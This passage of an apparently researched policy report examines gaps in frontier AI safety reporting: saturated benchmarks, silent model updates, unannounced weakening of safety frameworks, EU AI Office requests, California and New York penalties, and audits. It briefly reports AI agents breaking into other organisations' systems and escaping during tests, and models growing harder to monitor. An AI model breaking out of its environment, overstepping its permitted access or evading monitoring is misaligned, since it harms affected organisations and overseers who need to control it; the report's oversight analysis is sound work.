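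In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change gave it more successes. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which raised the estimate for long tasks.

Many of these problems arise because the test is nearly too easy for the best models. In January, METR (2026) expanded it from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had times measured with human testers, and the rest were estimates. On 8 May, just over three months later, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

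In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published more of METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the updated test has much longer tasks, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish some that would take a person about a working week.

Cybersecurity tests have the same problem. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes a warning from Stanford that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". It also reports a claim by the co-founder of Armadin that the company's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it has an interest in making that claim. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a perfect score for Astra on one such benchmark, ExploitBench.

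Once models score 100% on a test, testers need a harder one, but switching can make progress look like decline. Suppose a model scores 95% on the old test and its successor scores 60% on the new one. The successor looks weaker, but if the developer also runs the older model on the new test and it scores 40%, the comparison shows an improvement.

METR did something similar when it measured Claude Opus 4.5 on both its original and expanded task sets. Testing one model on both versions takes fairly little work, but the developer has to do it while the older model is still available.

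### When the model changes after its report

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how an AI system behaves for users and that the developer doesn't publicly disclose. A developer can make one without retraining the model, for example by editing the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message), loosening a safety filter, or sending some requests to a different model.

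Abraham and Bucknall examined whether an outsider could tell which version of a model a safety report described and whether people were still using that version. They didn't measure how often reports go out of date.

One study scored nine AI developers on up to 29 questions about version names, changelogs, safety tests and similar topics. It also scored seven companies that host other developers' models. One person did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary access to the models, and kept the evidence for each score. A co-author checked whether that evidence supported the scores. The developers averaged 44% of the available points.

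| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| A documented way to keep using one exact version | 5 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way to confirm that the model in use is the one in the safety report | 0 |

Anthropic is the partial exception. It states in its Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it tested the final released version, but some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions.

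OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers can choose a dated version of GPT-5, such as the one from 7 August 2025, but the card doesn't specify which version produced the results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. An official who searched for safety results under that name could easily find results for a model no longer in use.

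The same model can also behave differently depending on where people use it. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and a service for programmers disclosed exactly which model version ran the chatbot.

Outsiders could run their own tests to look for changes, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that ban benchmarking or could plausibly discourage it.

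Abraham and Bucknall looked only at public information, so a regulator might be able to get the missing details by asking. A code calculated from a version's contents can also identify that version. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with such a code, so a tester who recorded it can later confirm that the version is identical. A safety form could include this kind of code, but the code would need to cover the system prompt and filters as well as the model.

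Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that would require a developer to act after a change:

- A large change in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable shift in the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts would require the developer to update its documentation.
- Any change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the model's tools would require a log entry within a set period.

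Suppose Heron's developer loosens the filter that blocks dangerous biology questions. Heron's underlying abilities stay the same, so a rule that covered only changes to the model would not apply, but the component trigger would. If refusals fell far enough, the developer would also have to repeat its safety tests.

The component trigger looks easiest to enforce, because the developer knows when it has edited something and nobody has to agree on a threshold. But it could fill the log with hundreds of edits to the system prompt, and an official might have trouble finding the entry about the filter among them.

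The other two triggers need thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. They also warn that developers might train models to do well on the fixed tests. Changing the tests regularly would make this harder, but would also make scores harder to compare from year to year.

### When the safety framework changes

Developers often report whether a model is above or below a threshold in their safety framework. If a developer rewrites the threshold, "below our threshold" can mean something different in its next report. Most developers publish some account of their changes, such as a changelog or a blog post. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much these accounts leave out.

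Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A change to a commitment was material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Zhu then sorted the material changes by what someone would learn from reading only the developer's account:

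- The change was announced if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.
- It was partially announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or its general type, without explaining how it had changed.
- It was silent if the account didn't mention it even in general terms.

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient version:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

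lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Developers had published an account for eight of the 12 pairs. The other four were all from xAI, which published none. The eight pairs had 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts both silent and partially announced changes, is (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 118 / 392 = 30%.

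Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every 12 months. It announced the change only partially, writing in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence", so readers couldn't tell that the discussions might become less frequent.

OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, but the next version of its document kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned this. Meta, by contrast, announced that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

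Across all 12 pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to slightly less than half if the 173 new commitments are included. Zhu also counted a change as weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without these mixed changes, the share falls from 75% to 70%.

Developers were about as likely to mention weakening a commitment as strengthening one, but they tended to be vaguer about weakenings. On the lenient measure, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings went unannounced, a difference too small to mean much. On the strict measure, the figures were 70% and 52%.

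These rates depend a lot on judgement. Zhu, the study's only author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Claude models helped with the initial coding and did all the independent checks, so no other person coded the changes. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study.

The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mostly because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it looks more reliable. But it depends on how finely Zhu divided the documents, and it drops to 49% if sections are counted instead of commitments.

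### A revision with five material changes

Zhu traced one more revision to see how much difference a marked-up copy makes. In April 2026, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from version 3.0 to 3.1. The update made five material changes, weakening four commitments and adding one. Anthropic published a marked-up copy that showed every edit, along with a short entry in its version history and a changelog in the document itself.

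Both rates are zero for someone who read the marked-up copy, because they could find all five changes there. Someone who read only the other two accounts would learn about three. They would also learn that Anthropic had changed how it uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but not in which direction, so that change was partially announced. The fifth change, which affected the comparison that determines whether a risk report has to cover an internal model, was silent.

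strict rate = (1 + 1) / 5 = 40%

lenient rate = 1 / 5 = 20%

The silent change is one that a regulator would particularly want to know about, because it affects which models Anthropic has to report on.

The marked-up copy shows 15 edited passages, six of them purely editorial, and the reader still has to find the important ones among the other nine. Anthropic also chooses when to publish a marked-up copy, and it didn't publish one for its much larger revision from version 2.2 to 3.0. On the strict measure, Anthropic left 58 of that revision's 86 material changes unannounced.

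### When developers have to update

California requires a large developer that materially modifies its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months. When they update a framework, they must include a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

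Zhu argues that neither rule requires developers to list every change. A developer could explain that it had made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive, and give a good reason, without saying which ones it had relaxed. The strict rate was 60% for the three pairs completed before California's law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight pairs are too few to judge the law's effect, but there is no sign yet that it has made developers' accounts more complete.

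The AI Office receives each version, so its staff can compare the texts. The public can't always do this. Anthropic, for example, has withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, so readers can see a changelog but can't check it against the old texts.

Developers sometimes also replace a file without changing the version number. In March 2025, Meta did this with its framework, which had covered models that match or exceed existing frontier capabilities. It deleted "match or", which narrowed the range of models covered.

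The Code of Practice has separate rules for updating an EU Model Report. A signatory must do so if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. These grounds include:

- a material change in the model's abilities, tools or use
- a serious incident or near miss
- new evidence that the original tests were misleading, or much better ways of testing.

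If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a report update, it must finish the update before releasing the changed version. It must also send the AI Office a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed.

As written, these rules cover both a loosened filter and a test that has become too easy for models. But they mostly leave the developer to decide what is "material", and Abraham and Bucknall complain that such terms rarely come with clear thresholds. California likewise lets developers define in their own frameworks when a modified model needs a new transparency report.

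### Designing a form that can change

A form with fixed fields makes reports easiest to compare, at least at first. If every developer had to report the same test every year, an official could put the scores in a table and see the trend. But METR's expanded test lasted just over three months before the best model became too capable for it. A regulator that wrote a particular test into law could spend years collecting scores close to 100%.

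Rules that set only general principles avoid this problem, because developers can switch to a better test as soon as one exists. California's requirement to summarise risk assessments works much like this. But when a score changes, an official may not be able to tell whether the model or the test caused the change. A developer could also switch tests just as its scores became alarming.

A form could instead have a stable core and replaceable modules. The core would contain facts that matter for almost any test, such as the exact versions of the model and the test, the number of attempts, and how the developer counted refusals and cheating. The modules would specify tests for particular risks, and the regulator would replace a module when its tests stopped being useful for newer models. Scores from the old and new tests would not be directly comparable, so developers should have to run at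 least one older model on both. The regulator would also need enough technical staff to notice when a module needed replacing.

Reports could have expiry dates, much as a safety case can be valid for only a limited period. An official could see from the date alone that a report was overdue, and companies would be easier to compare if they all reported at the same time. However, any fixed period will sometimes be too long and sometimes needlessly short. A six-month limit would have been too long for METR's test, while the developer of an unchanged model might just copy its old report with a new date. Expiry dates are probably most useful as a backstop, for changes that should have triggered an update but didn't.

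Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. Microsoft's entry could have been "Framework discussions: every six months before, at least every 12 months now (weaker)". This would let an official follow a commitment from one version to the next even if the developer reorganised the whole document.

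The evidence that lists help is suggestive at best. Developers that published more separate items tended to have lower silent revision rates, but the comparison covered only eight pairs. A developer could also satisfy the rule with a marked-up copy that showed every edit without identifying the important ones.

A stable core with replaceable modules and an itemised change list seems the best combination for comparing reports over time. The list should cover changes to tests, models and commitments, so that an official who saw a lower score could check whether the developer had also changed the scoring or loosened the threshold. Officials could verify changes to commitments by comparing the old and new texts. For changes to the model, they would usually have to take the developer's word, unless the developer gave them a way to confirm which version people were using.

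## What regulators and auditors can do about a gap

An official who notices a gap in a safety report can ask the developer to fill it, but this achieves little if the developer can ignore the request or nobody can check the answer. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to require an answer, test a model itself and have it taken off the market. California and New York rely mainly on lawsuits by their attorneys general. Auditors have no power to punish developers but can see records that officials may never receive.

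### The AI Office's powers

The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, four main powers over companies that provide general-purpose models:

1. It can send a request for information. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, the request must specify the information and its purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. If the answer isn't good enough, it can evaluate the model or have independent experts do so. This can include access to source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.
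3. It can require the company to correct a breach or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission doesn't have to use these powers strictly in order. It can fine a company for a misleading answer without evaluating the model first.

The fine for an incomplete answer to an AI Office request is the most useful tool for dealing with omissions. A developer can put a vague description in its EU Model Report and argue that the Code of Practice calls for only "a description". But once the AI Office has asked for the number of attempts or the highest score, the developer can't claim it didn't know officials wanted that figure.

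A company may still be able to stall. If it doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine for not responding, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. That could take weeks, and people would keep using the model in the meantime.

The maximum fine is 3% of a year's sales, or about 11 days' worth. If the Commission catches one misleading answer in ten, the expected fine is at most about one day's sales. A company that expects to lose more than that by telling the truth, for example because it would have to delay a release, would still lose less by misleading officials.

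An order to withdraw a model could cost a company far more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks companies have more to fear from an order to stop using a system until they can prove it complies.

### The first requests

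The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he was well placed to know. The guide on Mondaq must be wrong to give the date as 29 August, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week.

One set of requests, about safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, didn't name the developers, but she told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they use outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. In October she added that the security questions covered whether companies run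 their models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Companies that signed the Code of Practice should already have covered outside evaluators in their EU Model Reports. The Commission may have found those entries not detailed enough, or some recipients may not have signed the Code. Meta, for example, hasn't signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

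The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies and was about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the compulsory form summarising their training data, or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

These copyright requests are a small real-world test of a common reporting format. Officials didn't need machine learning expertise to see that a company hadn't published the form. Within about three weeks of getting its powers, the Commission had demanded explanations from dozens of companies. The safety requests went to fewer companies and required custom questions.

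However, people could see that forms were missing much earlier. Providers had to publish them from August 2025. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an AI Office official complained the following March that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including this compulsory summary. The standard form made it easy to see which companies hadn't complied, but that wasn't enough to make them comply in the year before officials could enforce the rule.

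It also isn't clear that the Commission pursued companies that had published a form with very little in it. Euractiv had previously found that many developers gave only sketchy information about their training data. By Virkkunen's account, a developer that had published a sketchy summary and answered the Commission's informal questions wouldn't have received a request. According to Mondaq's guide, the requests went to companies that hadn't published "detailed summaries", which might include those with sketchy ones. If Virkkunen's account is more accurate, the Commission started with missing summaries and left sketchy ones for later.

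### Whether voluntary documents were enough

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests over the summer. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, the two companies had already given documents to the AI Office voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin writes that her outlet hadn't independently verified this.

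If the report is right, officials did notice that a developer's disclosure was inadequate, and they acted on it. But this episode is weak evidence for a common format. The two companies had chosen which documents to hand over, and the report doesn't indicate that officials compared those documents with a checklist. Officials also had an unusually strong reason to look for gaps, because they knew something had gone wrong. They would be less likely to notice an omission in a routine report on a model that has caused no trouble.

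OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, an official said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official added that the companies would provide more information and that the Commission might need to follow up formally.

### Incident reports that didn't add up

On 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days later, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that it had done so because the AI Office had received the companies' incident reports but still had no overall picture of what had happened (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Office had learned of some cases from the press.

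The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

A better incident form wouldn't have solved the main problem, which is that officials don't learn about incidents a developer leaves unreported. If a developer has ten serious incidents and files six complete reports, nothing in those reports reveals the other four. To find out about them, officials need each company to state its total regularly, even if it is zero. A company that reported a total of six when it had ten would then have given a false answer, for which the Commission could fine it.

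An honest company could still report the wrong number of incidents. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes seem not to know what their agents are doing. A regulator that treated every missing incident as concealment would therefore punish some companies for hiding incidents they had failed to detect. Poor monitoring is a serious failing, but it needs a different remedy.

| 2026 | What happened |
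|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers took effect |
| 24 August | The AI Office sent its first requests |
| October | News reports named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients |
| 6 November | The Commission sent both companies more questions about the incidents |
| 24 November | It had received their replies, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* |
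| December | It was still assessing the replies |

The next step may be a formal investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected the Commission to open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It hadn't fined either company. More than three months after the first requests, the public didn't know what the companies had answered or whether officials were satisfied.

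### A dispute over tests before release

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that these incidents fall under the AI Act's exemption for research and testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act, are concerned that it doesn't apply to research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* They call this one of several gaps in the law.

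The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a company suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources suggested a narrower argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

If the Commission is right only about losses of control, it can ask what went wrong after an agent escapes. It would have a weaker basis for asking about a worrying result from an ordinary test of an unreleased model, even though that result might have warned of the escape. A company could challenge such a request in court, and officials might have to wait for the ruling before they could get the missing result.

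### Who can report a gap

Outsiders found most of the omissions described in earlier sections by comparing documents, but they have no easy way to make a formal complaint to the AI Office. According to Help Net Security, people can't use the office's public complaints tool for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of general-purpose model providers. A researcher who finds that a system card has no human baseline can write to the office or publish the finding, but has no right to a formal investigation.

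Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain formally to the Commission. For example, a medical software company that used Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, could lodge a complaint if it suspected that Heron's developer had left out a safety test. It might hesitate, because it depends on the developer for access to the model.

Employees, contractors and others who work with a provider can also report anonymously through a whistleblower tool and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. But an anonymous tip can be hard to act on if only a few people knew about an unreported test, because any precise question from the AI Office might reveal the source to the company.

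The Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can also alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk. An outside researcher who persuaded the panel to send an alert would have a better chance of prompting an evaluation than one who only published a blog post.

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, used California's SB 53 to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules. The group compared OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex with the company's Preparedness Framework. It argued that because OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the framework required safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had written in the model's system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company meant to require those safeguards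 only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

This was a gap between two documents, so a form for either one alone might not have exposed it. An official would have noticed it more easily if the model report had listed every safeguard the framework required at the "High" level, with a yes or no beside each. But the list wouldn't have settled the dispute about what the framework meant. The Midas Project couldn't take that dispute to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can sue.

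### Staff, expertise and access to models

The AI Office has few staff for the size of its task, and published figures differ. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The New Indian Express later gave a total of around 125. The Next Web reported that the unit in charge of the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect. The Commission was also adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Some of the other figures may already include these 38.

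Whether that is enough depends on how closely the staff read each report. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming took roughly four person-months. If eight developers each submitted an EU Model Report every six months, there would be 16 reports a year. Reviewing one safety argument in each that thoroughly would take 64 person-months a year, or about five full-time reviewers.

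But a report has to cover more than one risk, and AP lists five areas, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Reviewing one argument for each would take 320 person-months, or about 27 full-time reviewers for a year. That is three-quarters of a 36-person unit, not counting the staff needed to send requests, follow up incidents and test models.

A common format could save a good deal of this time if junior staff used it to spot incomplete reports and send them back. It would save less time on judging whether a complete report was convincing, which took up much of the DeepMind review. Benifei told AFP that the office had nowhere near enough staff for the risks.

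Staff also need a model to test. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what companies tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That would let officials repeat a developer's test with better tools, or run one that the developer skipped. But a foreign government can delay testing. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again.

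Interviewing staff may also help, since an engineer can explain why a score is missing. AP reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' employees during investigations. But Mondaq's guide describes this power, and the power to inspect premises, only for certain AI systems, meaning products built on a model. The interview power might therefore not apply to an investigation of the model alone.

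### Penalties in California and New York

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The penalty applies if the developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, doesn't follow its own safety framework, or makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

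These are small sums for a large AI company. A company with annual sales of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour, while the EU could fine it up to $300 million. The harm to its reputation would probably be greater, especially if a court found it had lied about safety. An attorney general could also count several violations, but the law doesn't make clear whether a report with ten missing details contains ten violations or one.

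A false statement is easier to punish than an omission. If Heron's developer wrote that 60% was the highest score in any run, and its logs contained a run at 72%, the attorney general would have a fairly strong case. If the developer never mentioned its highest score, the attorney general would have to show that the report as a whole was misleading, or that the summary of results was too thin to comply. That case would be much weaker, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to report their highest score.

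A reporting form with precise questions would help the attorney general as well as the reader. If a developer answers "60%" to "What was the highest score in any run?", a prosecutor can try to show that the answer is false, which is much harder to do with a paragraph about "robust testing".

California's officials would also find it harder to get the missing facts. SB 53 has nothing like the EU's request for information, so the attorney general would have to use general investigative powers and would normally need some reason to suspect a breach. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of risks from internal models, but SB 53 doesn't give it the power to test those models.

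In New York, DIGIT could use its rule-making power to require specific details about each test, which would make omissions easier to see and punish. There are no cases yet, because the law doesn't take effect until January 2027.

### What an auditor can see

A reader of a safety report sees only what the developer chose to write. An auditor can compare it with the records behind it. For Heron's full report, which used STREAM's template, an auditor might check the following:

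| What the report states | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| The highest score in any run was 60% | Logs of all the runs, including any that staff stopped early |
| Staff spent two weeks improving the prompts | The prompts, and whether scores were still rising when the work stopped |
| The public version has web search | The settings on the live service |
| Two of the eight staff who considered the results disagreed | What the two wrote, and how their managers responded |

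An auditor who starts with the report and checks each number against the logs can find errors, but not missing results. To find those, the auditor has to start with the logs and check whether each important result appears in the report.

Suppose Heron's developer logged 500 test runs and left ten worrying ones out of its report. An auditor who rechecks only the runs in the report can't find any of the ten. An auditor who picks 50 runs at random from the logs has about a 65% chance of finding at least one, and picking 100 raises the chance to about 90%.

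The logs may be incomplete too, so the auditor needs another record to compare them with, such as computing bills. If the developer's testing team used 1,000 hours of computing time in a week and the logs account for only 600, the auditor should ask about the other 400. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a failed experiment.

None of this helps if nobody ran the test. An auditor then has to understand the risk well enough to think of the test, and should ideally have enough access to run it.

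An audit can range from a short visit to months of work with full access. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The higher levels depend partly on technical methods that aren't ready yet.

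They also want auditors to examine a company's internal use of its models, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety, as well as its released products. This would cover much of what a transparency report can omit. An auditor who had followed Heron from the start might know that managers had cancelled a study of human users in April, while someone reading the report in June would see only a complete set of benchmark results.

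A reporting form should record which level of assurance an audit reached. Otherwise a developer that let an auditor interview staff for two days could tick the same box as a developer that gave one access to its logs for six months.

### Compulsory audits and embedded evaluators

Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. Auditors will check whether a developer is complying with the law, which it could do with a weak safety framework. If Heron's framework required only one biology test, an auditor could confirm that the developer had run it and still have serious doubts about Heron.

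Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in September 2026 to use outside auditors under a White House accord. The accord has no legal force, so a company that appointed a weak auditor would risk little more than criticism.

Some developers have also begun to give outside evaluators long-term access. Anthropic has agreed to do this with METR, and OpenAI with four organisations. These embedded evaluators can ask follow-up questions the same day and notice things that leave little trace by the time of a yearly audit, such as an argument over whether to rerun a test.

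The main weakness of evaluators who work inside a company is that they depend on it. The company can end the arrangement or decline to renew it if they become inconvenient. After months in the same office, evaluators and staff may also start to share assumptions, including that a particular risk isn't worth testing for. A regulator could reduce the first problem by requiring the company to report publicly whenever it ends an evaluator's access early, and to let the evaluator publish its own account of why.

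Regulators don't automatically hear what evaluators learn. Apollo Research is limited in what it can publish from its conversations with OpenAI's employees. These limits protect OpenAI from inaccurate claims, but an official who read only Apollo's public report might not learn exactly what had worried Apollo's staff. Companies could agree to let evaluators speak to the AI Office in confidence, while the public gets a shorter version.

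### Choosing and paying the auditor

An auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a financial reason to be lenient. The developer could also approach three firms and hire the one that seemed least likely to object. Readers would see one favourable audit and not know about the other two firms, which is much like reporting only the best of three test runs. A form could include a question about which other auditors the developer approached and why it didn't hire them.

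The regulator, rather than the developer, could choose the auditor. The Commission can already do this under the AI Act when it has independent experts evaluate a model. A regulator could also keep a list of qualified firms, assign one at random and have the developer pay a fixed fee. But very few organisations understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and several of those already work for the developers or receive access from them. If a regulator excluded all of the organisations with such ties, it might have hardly anyone left to choose from.

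Cost is a reasonable concern, but mostly for smaller companies. If an audit takes five people six months at $25,000 per person per month, it costs $750,000. That is 0.15% of annual sales for a company with sales of $500 million, the threshold for the main reporting duties in California and New York. For a company with sales of $10 billion, it is less than 0.01%. Delay could be more expensive than the fee, because a developer that has to wait for an auditor before every release could lose customers to one that doesn't. Auditing the company's testing year-round would avoid most of that delay, although the auditor would still need time to examine the final version of each model.

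### Whether disclosure is enough

Critics of SB 53 object that it requires developers to disclose risks but not to reduce them. They are mostly right, because a large developer writes the safety framework it has to follow. A developer that reported an alarming test result could still release the model if its framework allowed this. An earlier version of New York's act would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but lawmakers dropped the ban.

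Disclosure can still affect what a company does, since customers, investors and employees read the reports. But a California official who obtains a result missing from a report and finds it alarming may have no power to act on it. An EU official in the same position could ask for safeguards or have the model restricted.

Stronger powers can also make companies less candid. Some AI companies have warned publicly about how dangerous AI could become. According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen suggested that such warnings might be marketing, and added that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. This is a sensible view about safety, but a developer that heard it might describe its next model more mildly.

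If reporting an alarming result could get a model banned, but leaving the field blank leads only to a letter from the regulator, a company is better off leaving it blank. To avoid this, a regulator would have to treat an unexplained blank at least as severely as a bad result, and give some credit to companies that report bad news early.

Researchers and campaigners mostly want the EU to use its powers sooner and more often. Before enforcement began, a group of them sent the Commission a letter urging it to act "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to shape enforcement for years. She wanted regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

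The Commission has been more cautious. One official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with companies. This may help it get information, because a company's staff will explain more to someone who isn't threatening to fine it, but the history of the training-data summaries suggests that it doesn't work on every company. Confrontation can also strain relations with the US. After the EU announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension.

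The worry that rules would be premature is reasonable for compulsory tests, but it applies less to checks on what developers report. An auditor can confirm that a developer disclosed its highest score even if the law doesn't specify which test to use.

In November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent EU leaders an open letter about this. They argue, in Uuk's summary, that the most demanding duties under the AI Act depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to gain the ability to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

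Checking evaluation results looks like the most practical of these requests to start with. The AI Office could pick a few tests from each EU Model Report, ask for the complete logs and rerun the tests in its own environment. Developers wouldn't know in advance which tests it would pick, so they would have a reason to report all of them accurately.
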